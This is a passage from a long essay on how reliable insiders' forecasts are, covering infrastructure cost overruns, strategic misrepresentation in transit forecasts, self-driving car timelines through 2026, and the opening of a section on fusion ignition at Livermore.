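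In 2003 the UK Treasury told officials to adjust their estimates of cost, benefits and duration for optimism, using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to work out the percentages, called uplifts, to add to cost estimates, and adopted the method in 2004. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the method was first used on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The record of 46 comparable rail projects suggested that the promoters' estimate was too low, and an independent review added an uplift to it.

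The tram that Edinburgh went on to build is a poor test of the method, despite its notorious overruns, because tie, the council's tram company, relied mainly on a detailed risk analysis of its own project. The inquiry into the project criticised tie for not following the guidance on optimism when it prepared its business cases, The Herald reported. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21*, tie's staff listed the things that could go wrong, gave each one a probability and a range of costs, and ran a computer simulation to see how the costs might add up. By December 2007 the analysis had produced a risk allowance of just under £49 million, within a total of £498 million. The allowance was supposed to have a 90% chance of being enough.

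The method was standard, and choosing 90% was cautious. But the staff had assumed that the design and the moving of underground pipes and cables would be largely finished before they signed the main construction contract. They had acknowledged in their business case in October that the design wouldn't be ready. When someone suggested another £25 million for design changes, a member of the project team wrote "ALARM BELLS ALL OVER THE PLACE, WHAT ADDITIONAL £25 M???" The allowance for the pipes and cables was about £11.5 million, but that work overran by about £50 million. A simulation can add up the risks correctly and still be badly wrong if the people who supply the numbers are too optimistic.

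The council and the Scottish government had £545 million for a line from the airport to Newhaven, which they expected to open in 2011, according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*. A shorter line, ending at York Place in the city centre, opened in 2014 and cost £835.7 million. It opened about seven years after the 2007 business case instead of the expected four, a slip factor of about 1.75. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25* puts the cost of the full line at more than £1,043 million, almost double the budget.

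Adding the average rail uplift would have brought the estimate closer to the final cost but left it far too low. Without the risk allowance, the 2007 estimate was about £449 million, and adding 44.7% gives £650 million. The shortened line cost £186 million more than that. The comparison is rough, partly because the uplift excludes inflation and the final bill may include it. But an average uplift isn't meant to set an upper limit on costs, so a city that couldn't afford a bad overrun would have needed a larger uplift.

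It is hard to tell from this record how well reference-class forecasting works. Flyvbjerg says that none of the several hundred forecasts in his earlier studies used the method. Those forecasts are strong evidence that ordinary forecasts are biased, but they can't show that corrected ones do better. Testing that would require comparing corrected forecasts with the eventual results, including for projects that governments cancelled after seeing the higher figure.

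An outsider who uses the method doesn't need to know why the original estimates were low. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* recommends it both for promoters who have fooled themselves and for those who understate costs on purpose. However, the correction works only while promoters keep estimating in the same way, because a promoter who knows that the ministry will add 45% to his figure can start with a lower one.

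## The view that stated dates are targets or bids for support

Some people think many insiders state dates to get something, and may privately expect quite different ones. Such an insider isn't really forecasting, just as a promoter isn't when he lowers his figure because he knows the ministry will raise it. If this view is right, a missed date shows little about what the insider knew.

Knowingly giving an overly favourable estimate to win approval or money is usually called strategic misrepresentation. But a target isn't necessarily dishonest. A manager may give his team a deadline that he thinks they have a one-in-five chance of meeting, because he expects them to work faster that way. If the team understands this, he has deceived nobody. But if someone repeats the deadline to investors, they may mistake it for a forecast.

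Announcing an early date for a technology can persuade an engineer to join, an investor to pay now or a rival to give up. It can also help win public funding, since a legislature may refuse to fund a machine that won't work for decades. The date can have these effects even if it is wrong, and it usually has them before anyone can check it.

If an insider chose his date purely for its effect, an outsider shouldn't move his own estimate earlier or later in response, just as a buyer shouldn't think better or worse of a car when the salesman praises every car.

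### Cooked forecasts

Much of the evidence comes from American cities that wanted federal grants for urban railways. In the Alan M. Voorhees Transportation Center's *Interview with Martin Wachs* (2015), the urban planning professor recalls a former student whose agency asked her to show that a light rail line deserved a grant. Her model predicted 2,000 to 3,000 riders a day. Her supervisor said the agency needed at least 30,000 or 40,000. She changed all her assumptions, reached 7,000 and said she couldn't ethically go further. The agency told her that if this was her best, she was fired and someone else would do it.

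If the agency did find someone more willing to comply, anyone who later compared the published forecast with the actual ridership would have thought its modellers incompetent, even though her first forecast may have been quite good.

Another of Wachs's former students told him a similar story about the Miami subway. Wachs (2009) reports in *Political Aspects of Forecasting* that the forecast was 202,000 riders a day and the actual figure was 36,700. Los Angeles later hired the same consulting firm because of its "track record of success", which Wachs took to mean success in winning the grant.

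Planners, engineers and economists told Wachs in interviews that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. Lave (1991), in *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game*, quotes him as saying he knew at least five people who lost their jobs and were blacklisted because they wouldn't revise a forecast or had talked to newspapers. Wachs thought the practice was "nearly universal", but he had studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

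He blamed the institutions more than the forecasters, and some of the forecasters don't seem to have been lying. Lave describes idealistic city planners who find a ridership forecast too low, decide the income data must be wrong, and adjust it until the answer looks reasonable. They may end up believing the result. *Explaining suspect behaviour of travel demand forecasters*, based on interviews with 29 forecasters in the United States and Canada, found that those most likely to introduce bias assumed their work had little effect on policy anyway, so they may not have felt they were deceiving anyone.

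### The 258 projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a former student of Wachs, looked for the same pattern in a much larger sample. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects from 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998 and worth about $90 billion. It compares each project's inflation-adjusted final cost with the estimate when the decision to build was made. The final cost was higher in 86% of cases, and the average overrun was 28%. Flyvbjerg's averages for rail, bridges and tunnels, and roads come from this study.

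The three researchers argued that promoters had lied, and they did so by ruling out other explanations. Honest technical mistakes didn't fit, because the errors were mostly in one direction and showed no significant trend over time, either among the 111 projects with a known year of decision or among the 246 with a known year of completion. Optimism would explain the direction of the errors, but the researchers thought a whole profession couldn't stay optimistic for 70 years without learning. They concluded that promoters had learned that low estimates get projects started and rarely bring a penalty.

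A promoter can mislead people without stating anything false, for example by giving a date for a technology that assumes nothing will go wrong. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* gives a similar example involving costs. Eurotunnel, the company that owns the Channel Tunnel, told investors in its 1987 prospectus that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, and the tunnel ended up costing about twice the forecast. *The Economist* pointed out that anyone who took the estimate for an average outcome was in effect deceived, because it was closer to the best possible outcome.

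Other promoters said they kept estimates low to save public money, because contractors would use up a generous budget. Managers sometimes defend tight deadlines with the same argument. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues objected that a false estimate can lead a government to choose the wrong project, which wastes more money than the low estimate saves.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues' argument is weakest where it rules out optimism. The students who were late with their theses had no grant to win, and finance chiefs learn slowly even though they get far more feedback than railway planners. The team said it hadn't given final proof of lying, and Flyvbjerg later named both optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation as problems of conventional forecasting.

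The measurements are also disputed. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) criticised the study's method in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* and called its conclusions unfounded. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018) replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* with a list of good and bad practices. The bad ones included mixing inconsistent baselines and removing outliers.

The choice of baseline matters because projects change after approval. Los Angeles's Blue Line, for example, gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, so the finished railway differed slightly from the one in the estimate. The 2002 study still used the early estimate, because that was the figure the decision-makers had, and because promoters sometimes leave out expensive parts on purpose and add them later. A company that promises a machine by a certain date can likewise blame a delay on improvements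 to the design, and outsiders will find that explanation just as hard to judge.

### Five honest teams

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, argue that honest errors need not average zero across the projects that governments build, even if they do across all proposed projects. Governments tend to build the projects that look cheap, and some look cheap only because forecasters happened to underestimate their costs.

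Suppose five teams compete to build a machine that would take any of them four years. Each makes an honest estimate that is equally likely to be three, four or five years, independently of the others, and the customer hires the team with the lowest. The winning estimate will be three years unless all five teams say four or more, which has a probability of (2/3)^5, or about 13%. So about 87% of the time the winner promises three years and delivers a year late. It delivers early only if all five say five years, which happens one time in 243.

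The estimates average four years, which is exactly right, but the winning estimate averages about 3.14 years. The winner is therefore about ten months late on average, even though nobody lied or was optimistic. More competition makes this worse. With only two teams, the winner would be late 56% of the time.

Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the effect with 461 projects on the shortlist for Sweden's national transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then seemed to give the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects overran their estimated costs by about 15% on average. When it was 50%, they overran by about 30%, slightly more than the average in the 258 projects. So selection could explain the whole overrun if honest errors are that large, but Eliasson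 and Fosgerau assumed the size of the errors rather than measuring it. They said they had refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and that there was substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

Selection is a weaker explanation for why forecasts didn't improve. In the simulation, the overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the estimating errors, so better methods should have reduced it. Unless competition grew fiercer at the same time, either the methods never improved much in practice or something besides selection kept overruns high.

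A similar selection can affect technology forecasts without a formal contest. Investors presumably like founders who promise early results, and reporters like to quote bold dates. People who think a technology is 50 years away seldom take jobs building it. The dates that reach the public could therefore be too early on average even if every insider was honest. An outsider should still expect the technology later than the stated date, but has no reason to think the insider is hiding a different forecast.

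### Telling belief from pitch

Lying, optimism and selection all produce late projects, so an outsider needs other evidence to tell them apart. The most direct evidence is an internal document written in the same month as the public statement, because honest people may change their minds over a longer gap. If the internal date is later, the public date was a pitch, and the internal one should count as the insiders' forecast. If the two dates agree, the insiders probably weren't lying, though they may still have been optimistic. For driverless cars, internal documents from Uber and Cruise allow some comparison.

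Public and internal dates also need separate slip factors. Suppose a company privately expects a project to take four years, publicly says two, and finishes in five. The public date has a slip factor of 2.5 and the private one 1.25. Applying the public factor to the company's next private forecast would give an estimate twice as long as applying the private factor.

But internal documents have audiences too. If Wachs's student had given in, her agency's files might have contained only the number her supervisor wanted. Early drafts and working notes are therefore better evidence than an official internal schedule.

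Another test is whether the error changes with the audience. An optimist should give engineers and investors much the same date, while someone seeking support will adjust it to the listener. Wachs compared highways with public transport in the United States, where a formula distributes highway money but public transport projects depend on discretionary grants or on Congress. Planners use the same forecasting models for both, yet highway overruns are rarer and smaller.

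The larger overruns on railways fit the idea that competition for money distorts forecasts, but railways may also be harder to build. Flyvbjerg and colleagues offered the funding explanation for their road and rail figures only as speculation. Roads also overran, by 20% on average, so competition for grants can't be the full explanation. A better test would be to compare estimates for the same project before and after approval, as one might with the Space Shuttle or ITER, an international fusion reactor.

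Outsiders can also ask what the speaker staked on the date. Lave proposed that consultants should return their fees if a forecast missed by more than a set margin or, better still, build and run the railway at the cost they had forecast. Suppose a forecast costs a consultant 40% of his fee to produce. If he must refund the whole fee after a miss, he can expect a profit only if he thinks the forecast has more than a 40% chance of holding. Accepting those terms shows that he thinks so, though he may still be wrong.

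An insider's stake in a technology is evidence that he believes his stated date only if the stake depends on that date. A founder with all his money in the company loses a great deal if the technology never works, but an early date may raise the value of his shares today. Agreeing to a penalty for late delivery is better evidence, and so is making a decision that would be ruinous if the date were wrong, such as closing the old factory early.

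Forecasters risk less damage to their reputations than it seems, because people forget the original promise. Lave cites Portland, Oregon, where planners first forecast 42,400 daily riders for 1990. Shortly before the railway opened, they were forecasting 17,000 a day for the first year. About 20,000 people a day rode it, and the local media reported a success.

### AI chief executives

Critics apply this view to the heads of AI companies, who compete with one another for investors and staff. They think outsiders should give the executives' stated dates little weight and listen instead to independent forecasters, or to employees speaking off the record.

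Some critics have also compared the dates with the companies' own revenue projections, which in 2025 looked modest for firms that expected to build AGI within a few years. Defenders reasonably replied that sales lag behind what the technology can do. They also suggested that OpenAI had kept its projections low because investors wouldn't believe higher ones. If so, the company was adjusting its numbers to suit its audience, as the critics suspected.

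A better defence is that some AI leaders give the same early dates when doing so could hurt their companies. They say that the technology may soon be dangerous, and ask governments to regulate it or the whole industry to slow down. An executive who only wanted money would have little reason to invite regulation. But it is hard to judge how much these statements could hurt their companies. Warning that a product will soon be immensely powerful also advertises it, and rules that bind every company may hurt small rivals most.

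Employees who give up pay or shares to leave, and then repeat the early dates, are more convincing because they no longer have a product to sell. Their sacrifice is good evidence that they believe those dates, but weaker evidence of what insiders in general believe, because colleagues who expect slower progress have less reason to resign and the public seldom hears from them.

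## Whether fleet data helped self-driving companies forecast driverless service

Self-driving car companies had more private data than most insiders have. Their test cars recorded how far they drove and when a person had to take over, and outsiders saw little of this. The companies publicly gave dates for driverless service. A lawsuit and several leaks have since revealed some of what they projected or measured in private.

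Most of the dates that self-driving companies forecast for driverless service were much too early. The companies had plenty of data about ordinary driving, but much of the delay came from rare events, which the data hardly covered. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, did have an estimate of how far its cars were from driving as safely as people. The estimate was dismal, but Cruise was still planning to launch within months.

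### Google's targets

Google co-founder Larry Page set the company's self-driving project two challenges, according to *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* by Dan Schwarz, who later worked on the project. In early 2009, Page asked for a car that could drive itself along ten 100-mile routes in California within two years. The team finished three months early, a slip factor of about 0.9. In 2015, he asked for 1,000 driverless rides a week within a year. Five years later, Waymo, which grew out of the project, was giving only about 50 to 200 a week.

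Both challenges were targets, so missing one doesn't prove that anyone forecast badly. But the team had six more years of data in 2015 and did far worse, probably because the task was so different.

Suppose a car needs human help once every 200 miles on average. It has about a 61% chance of finishing a 100-mile route without help, so a team that can keep trying would need about 16 or 17 attempts to complete ten routes. If the same car gave 1,000 five-mile rides a week, it would need help about 25 times a week, with nobody in the driver's seat. A car that is good enough for the 2009 challenge could therefore be far too unreliable for the 2015 one.

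Chris Urmson, who ran the project, gave his own date at the TED conference in early 2015. He said his eldest son was 11 and due to take his driving test in four and a half years, and MyJoyOnline quotes him as adding, "My team are committed to making sure that doesn't happen." That is also closer to a target than a forecast, and it isn't clear what would count as meeting it. In October 2020, about a year after Urmson's date, Waymo opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Teenagers elsewhere still needed a licence, and most still do.

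Even inside Waymo, nobody had complete information. When Schwarz worked there, the company had about 1,000 staff, and he found that departments varied in their access to the safety data and in how they defined what they were measuring. Engineers disagreed widely about which projects would make the car safer. He tried a prediction market to pool their opinions, but managers wouldn't support it. An insider at a company like this may know a lot about one part of the car and have to guess about the rest.

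### Uber's 75,000 cars

Uber's projections were far more specific. Around May 2016 it projected that it would make 13,000 self-driving vehicles by 2019, and four months later it raised the number to over 75,000, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn't believe in Uber's self-driving taxis* (2019). It expected to stop using safety drivers, who sit at the wheel ready to take over, by 2020, and to have tens of thousands of driverless taxis in 13 large cities by 2022. In a presentation from early 2016, Uber projected that self-driving cars would make a profit by 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019*.

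The accounts differ on the date for the 75,000 cars. FreightWaves gives 2022, while *Uber spent $28m per month on robo-taxis* (Chesterton, 2019) gives 2019, as does a TechCrunch report summarised in The Rideshare Guy's *Uber's Ambitious and Expensive Plan to Get Self-Driving Technology*.

The projections became public because Waymo sued Uber over stolen trade secrets and claimed $1.85 billion in damages. Uber's lawyers hired an accountant, Walter Bratic, to rebut that figure, and he submitted the projections to the court. He argued in the *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic* (2017) that Waymo's expert had relied on a single slide summarising an analysis that Uber never used, and that the slide's assumptions had proved wrong within 18 months. Bratic put the damages at no more than $605,000. He was working for Uber, which stood to gain if its old projections looked unreliable, so his report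 isn't neutral evidence of how seriously Uber had taken them.

Still, Uber gave these numbers in both public and private presentations, according to Mind Matters. That is some evidence against strategic misrepresentation, although a division seeking a bigger budget has reasons to sound optimistic internally too.

Test results also seem unlikely to justify raising a projection almost sixfold in four months. Uber's self-driving laboratory in Pittsburgh was little more than a year old. The new number looks more like a plan for how many cars Uber would want if the technology worked than a conclusion from driving data.

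Uber's driving data, leaked in 2017, showed that its test fleet's weekly mileage roughly quadrupled in a month, from 5,000 miles in early February to just over 20,000 in early March (Fortune, 2017). But the fleet's reliability didn't improve steadily from month to month, according to Fleet Management Weekly's *Leaked Internal Uber Documents Show Rocky Self-Driving Car Progress*.

In November 2017 Uber agreed to buy up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos, starting as early as 2019, once the technology was ready (Huddleston 2017, *Uber Exec*). Four months later one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber suspended testing. FreightWaves reports that the system had detected the pedestrian but that Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking.

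By 2020, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit had warned the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, by email that the car "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers", according to Slashdot's *How Uber Wasted $2.5 Billion on Self-Driving Cars*. After five years and about $2.5 billion, the car couldn't go more than half a mile without having a problem. In December 2020, Uber handed the unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in the startup as part of the deal, according to Peers in *Uber's Costly Exit From Self-Driving Car Business*.

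### Cruise's own numbers

Cruise first planned to open a robotaxi service to the public in 2018, then moved the date to the end of 2019, according to the technology news site The Information. In April 2019 the head of Honda, which had invested in Cruise, took a demonstration ride. About 20 minutes in, the software shut off while the car was moving, and the backup driver had to take control. Attempts to restart it failed, so Cruise sent a second car to finish the demonstration.

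Cruise had been tracking its progress since 2017 with internal milestones based on how often its cars had safety incidents and how serious they were. The Information reported that, based on calculations from 2017, Cruise's system would be 5% to 11% as safe as a human driver at the end of 2019, measured by how often it crashed. If that means miles driven per crash, Cruise's cars would crash 9 to 20 times as often as human drivers.

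This number was private information about what was delaying Cruise, and anyone who took it seriously should have doubted the 2019 launch. An outsider who had only this number could have made a better forecast than the company's public date. But the milestones don't show what Cruise's managers privately expected. The managers may have hoped for a sudden improvement, or planned to launch on a few easy streets where the cars would crash less.

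Cruise also had a better way to measure safety than counting miles. Every time a safety driver took over, engineers recreated the situation in a simulator to find out whether the car would have hit anything. *GM/Cruise leaks show them way, way behind Waymo* (a 2019 commentary on the leak) called this a good start, but said outsiders could learn almost nothing from the figures that companies had to publish by law. It estimated that Cruise was still about ten times worse than Google had been in 2015.

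In December 2020 Cruise was testing what it called fully driverless cars in San Francisco, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. It later carried members of the public with nobody at the wheel, but General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Tesla's million robotaxis

Tesla would have had a large advantage if the amount of data were what mattered. By March 2017 its cars had driven 222 million miles on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Waymo had driven at least 636,000 test miles in California, and Cruise had driven 9,776 there in 2016. Fortune acknowledged that Autopilot miles weren't the same as driverless ones but called the data "a huge asset" for machine learning.

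In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the company would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The roboticist Rodney Brooks noted in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that it had none at the end of that year. In July 2020 Musk predicted that Tesla would reach full autonomy that year, and in December he predicted it for 2021. Brooks thought the predictions had pushed up Tesla's share price.

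Tesla removed the safety operators from its first robotaxis in January 2026, more than five years after Waymo's launch in Chandler. In November 2026, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless cars, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

Waymo's fleet also grew far more slowly than its early deals suggested. In 2018 it announced agreements for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but in December 2025 it had a little over 3,000 vehicles. "Up to" sets no minimum, so the deals weren't forecasts, but people could easily have read them as forecasts.

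The open cases below run to December 2026.

| Claim | What happened | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|
| Page, 2009 (target): ten 100-mile routes within two years | Done in about 21 months | 0.9 |
| Urmson, 2015 (target): no driving test for his son in four and a half years | Public driverless rides in one Phoenix suburb in October 2020, but most people still need a licence | 1.2 if the first public rides count, at least 2.6 if nobody should need a licence |
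| Page, 2015 (target): 1,000 driverless rides a week within a year | 50 to 200 a week by 2020, about 50,000 by May 2024 | Between about 5 and 9 |
| Uber, 2016: 13,000 self-driving vehicles by 2019, later 75,000 | Uber gave up the unit in 2020 | Never delivered |
| Cruise, mid-2019: public robotaxis by the end of 2019 | Still testing with an employee in the car in December 2020 | Over 2.5 |
| Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020, and 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register in November 2026 | Over 4.5 |

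These are the claims people remember, so their median isn't a base rate. Brooks had a somewhat fairer sample. In March 2017, before anyone knew how the predictions would turn out, he saved a web page listing predictions about driverless cars. By January 2021, 12 of the 21 predictions on his slide had missed their dates, and none of the other nine had come true yet. Brooks is a strict judge, however. He didn't count Waymo's Chandler service as driverless, because Waymo had people watching the cars remotely.

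### Why miles driven said so little

Rare events account for much of the danger in driving, and a test fleet hardly ever meets them. A simple calculation, which the RAND Corporation made well known, shows how large the problem is. Suppose that human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate at the time, and a company wants to show that its cars do better. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate, then:

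chance of no deaths in *m* miles = e^(−rate × *m*)

The company needs to drive so far without a death that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives:

*m* = −ln(0.05) ÷ rate = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A company's cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to give it 95% confidence that their death rate was below that of human drivers. At the 20,000 miles a week that Uber's fleet was driving in March 2017, that would take about 264 years. A death along the way would raise the number of miles required, and so would a major software change, because different software would have driven the earlier miles.

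According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?*, Google's cars drove over two million test miles while Urmson worked there and had about 25 accidents, mostly minor. That was too few miles for Google's insiders to learn the cars' death rate, even with data on every mile. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 98% chance of driving that far without killing anyone, and cars ten times as dangerous would still have had an 80% chance.

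Engineers can learn faster from less serious accidents. In 2015 American road accidents killed 35,092 people and injured 2.4 million, or about 68 injuries for every death. By the same rough calculation, a company could show that its cars had a lower injury rate than human drivers after about four million miles without an injury. But to draw conclusions about deaths, it would have to assume that cars that avoid nonfatal injuries also avoid deaths. The company could use even fewer miles if it counted simulated crashes, but it would have to make an even bigger assumption.

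A forecaster has to know how fast a car is improving as well as whether it is safe, and early progress is misleading. Suppose a car has one common problem that occurs every 1,000 miles and 100 rare ones that each occur once every million miles. It fails about once every 909 miles. When engineers fix the common problem, it fails once every 10,000 miles, which is 11 times better. Fixing one of the rare problems then improves reliability by only 1%. To double reliability, the engineers must fix 50 of them, and a fleet that drives 20,000 miles a week will encounter each one about once a year.

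An insider who extrapolated from the first year's results would forecast that success was very close. The data and the calculation would be accurate, but the trend would mostly reflect progress on easy problems that had already been solved.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, describes improving reliability as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and each further nine takes about as much again. In a 2025 interview he guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there, but said he didn't know which. At those rates, four more nines would take about seven to ten years. So one of the best-placed insiders in the industry was unsure how much progress his own team had made, and to forecast driverless service he would also have had to know how many nines it required.

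Google knew that rare events mattered. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) pointed readers to a part of Urmson's talk about handling "both the expected and the rare", including drivers who run red lights and some close encounters with birds. But a company can only show the strange events that its cars have already met, and how well they handled those is little evidence of how many others they have yet to meet.

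### Demonstrations

Karpathy also says that Waymo gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. He thought the technology was very close, but it took many more years. Brooks recalls in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that he had a similar ride on a highway in 2012, and that in 1987 he had attended a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich.

A ride without any need for help is weak evidence that a self-driving car is good, because a bad car can also give one. Suppose one car needs help every 50 miles on average and another every 50,000. On a ten-mile demonstration, the bad car has about an 82% chance of needing no help, and the good car almost 100%. A passenger who thought beforehand that he was equally likely to be in either car should raise his odds of being in the good one only from even to about 1.2 to 1. If the car does need help,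 it is about 900 times as likely to be the bad one.

So the Honda executive's failed ride was much more informative than Karpathy's perfect one, even though a software crash isn't quite the same as a driving mistake. Companies also choose the route, the weather and the time of day for a demonstration, which makes a perfect ride even weaker evidence. Insiders know how many rides failed before the one that visitors saw, but they can make the same mistake as visitors if they judge progress by what the car can do on a good day.

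A demonstration of another technology can be better evidence that a product is close. If a mistake does little harm and someone can check the work before using it, a product can go on sale while it still fails often. A driverless car has to get nearly every decision right within moments, and a mistake may kill someone, so the gap between demonstration and product is unusually wide.

### Outsiders and candid insiders

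Brooks published his forecasts on 1 January 2018. He was a robotics insider who had founded a company whose cleaning robots are in tens of millions of homes, but he had no private data from the self-driving companies. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major American city, even with fixed pick-up points, before the early 2020s. (His 2021 scorecard lists the forecast year as 2022, but his 2026 scorecard lists it as 2021.) He expected such services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028.

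The first two of these forecasts have held up if Waymo's Chandler service doesn't count. The 2028 one will probably hold too, since Waymo and its rival Zoox were still far short of 50 cities in late 2026. But "no earlier than" forecasts are easy to get right. Someone who said driverless taxis would never arrive would also have passed all of these tests. Brooks's record shows that he was right to reject the companies' dates, but it shows less about when he expected the technology to arrive.

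He also said that no service in a major city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo's passengers would probably say that it already does, although they may have to walk a short way to the car. Brooks replies that remote staff still help Waymo's cars, so they aren't driverless in the sense that everyone was promising in 2018. He has a point, but he relaxed the same requirement when he judged his 50-city forecast. The verdict on at least one of his dates therefore depends on which definition of "driverless" he applies.

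Some people inside the industry were as sceptical as Brooks. In early 2016 an AI researcher who had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the subject began offering even bets that self-driving taxis would be available to the public in ten American cities by July 2023. He thought the chance was 60%. People in the field tended to think even 30% was too high, and his forecast seemed crazy to the three people he spoke to who worked on self-driving cars. By July 2023, only Phoenix clearly qualified.

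His forecast of 60% has a Brier score of 0.36, while 30% would have scored 0.09 and 10% would have scored 0.01. He now thinks he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. One event can't show whether he is right about that. But his score would have been better if he had moved his forecast towards those of the three insiders, as people who trust private data would have advised.

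Three people are a small sample, and he was recalling conversations from years earlier. It is also unclear whether these insiders relied on fleet data. They may instead have spent enough time around the cars to know how many things went wrong. Still, their answers suggest that the companies' public dates were poor evidence of what their engineers believed.

### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo eventually succeeded, and then grew quickly. It went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to over 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and it now operates in 15 markets. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that it reached 500,000 in March 2026, less than a year after passing 250,000. Anyone who concluded from Uber's failure that driverless taxis weren't coming was also wrong.

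Rare events still disrupt driverless service. Waymo stopped service in San Antonio for five months after its cars got stuck on flooded roads. A Waymo spokesperson told KSAT in *Are driverless cars 'Waymo' or way less expensive?* (2026) that the company had updated its software to detect floodwater better and had checked areas that flood. Waymo's cars there also don't use freeways, so when KSAT's reporters took one to the airport, the trip lasted 31 minutes instead of about 15.

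In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars drove into active construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Waymo also filed two safety recalls. By the end of 2025 its cars had driven 171 million miles, far more than any test fleet in 2016, and they still encountered situations they couldn't handle. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, has said that something a person might see once in a lifetime happens to a fleet this size every week or month.

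Tesla is further behind, and its status is harder to establish. It began offering rides in Austin in June 2025 with safety operators on board and removed them in January 2026, according to *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* (UA.News, 2026). But in August, Bonk was still unsure whether the whole Austin fleet had gone driverless (*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). Tesla claimed over a million unsupervised miles in early September, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

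In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that these may include miles with a supervisor on board. Tesla has more vehicles than Waymo on the Texas register, but a registered car does not necessarily carry passengers. Tesla still has no permit for a driverless passenger service in California.

The recovery makes some early insiders' forecasts look better. Urmson's date was only about a year early if he meant the first public rides. But his project was the one that succeeded, and nobody could be sure in 2015 that it would. An investor who trusted Uber's or Cruise's date would have waited for a service that the company eventually abandoned. The first company to deliver will be less late than most of the others, so its slip factor understates the typical insider's.

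Once Waymo's cars worked, their expansion was easier to forecast, even for outsiders. When the researcher lost his bets in 2023, he guessed that ten of the 50 largest American cities would have driverless taxis in about two and a half years, or around the start of 2026. He said he knew only what had been publicly announced about the field. Waymo reached ten markets in February 2026, although his definition of a city was a little stricter.

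Waymo's insiders should now have an advantage, because they know how many cars they will have and which cities they will open next. In February 2026 Tekedra Mawakana, its co-chief executive, said she expected a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Sherwood News (2026). In November InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* still put weekly paid rides at over 500,000. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, discussed an unconfirmed total equivalent to about 920,000 a week, so Mawakana may have been nearly right. But the freeway ban shows that knowing Waymo's plans doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, even for the same year.

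In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks now thinks the most important measure is how often people have to intervene. In 2021 he complained that Waymo wouldn't say whether each remote overseer looked after more than one car. The intervention rate affects both how well the cars drive and what they cost to run, and it is much closer to the cause of any further delay than miles driven. If a Waymo insider forecasts when its taxis will be cheaper than ones with drivers, outsiders should ask how often the cars need help and how quickly that number is falling.

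## Why Livermore expected fusion ignition a decade early

Self-driving companies could test their cars on the kind of roads they hoped to serve, but scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, had to forecast what a laser with more than 50 times the energy of any before it would do. They had three decades of data from smaller lasers and expected fusion ignition by the end of September 2012, but they didn't achieve it until December 2022.

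### The machine and the deadline

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Livermore's fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse only at enormous temperatures and pressures. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron, which usually escapes. If the fuel is dense enough to trap the helium, the helium heats it and causes more fusion, so the reaction briefly sustains itself. Physicists call this ignition. Livermore and its partners used a simpler test, which required the fuel to release at least as much energy as the laser delivered, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a report by the US Congress's auditors.

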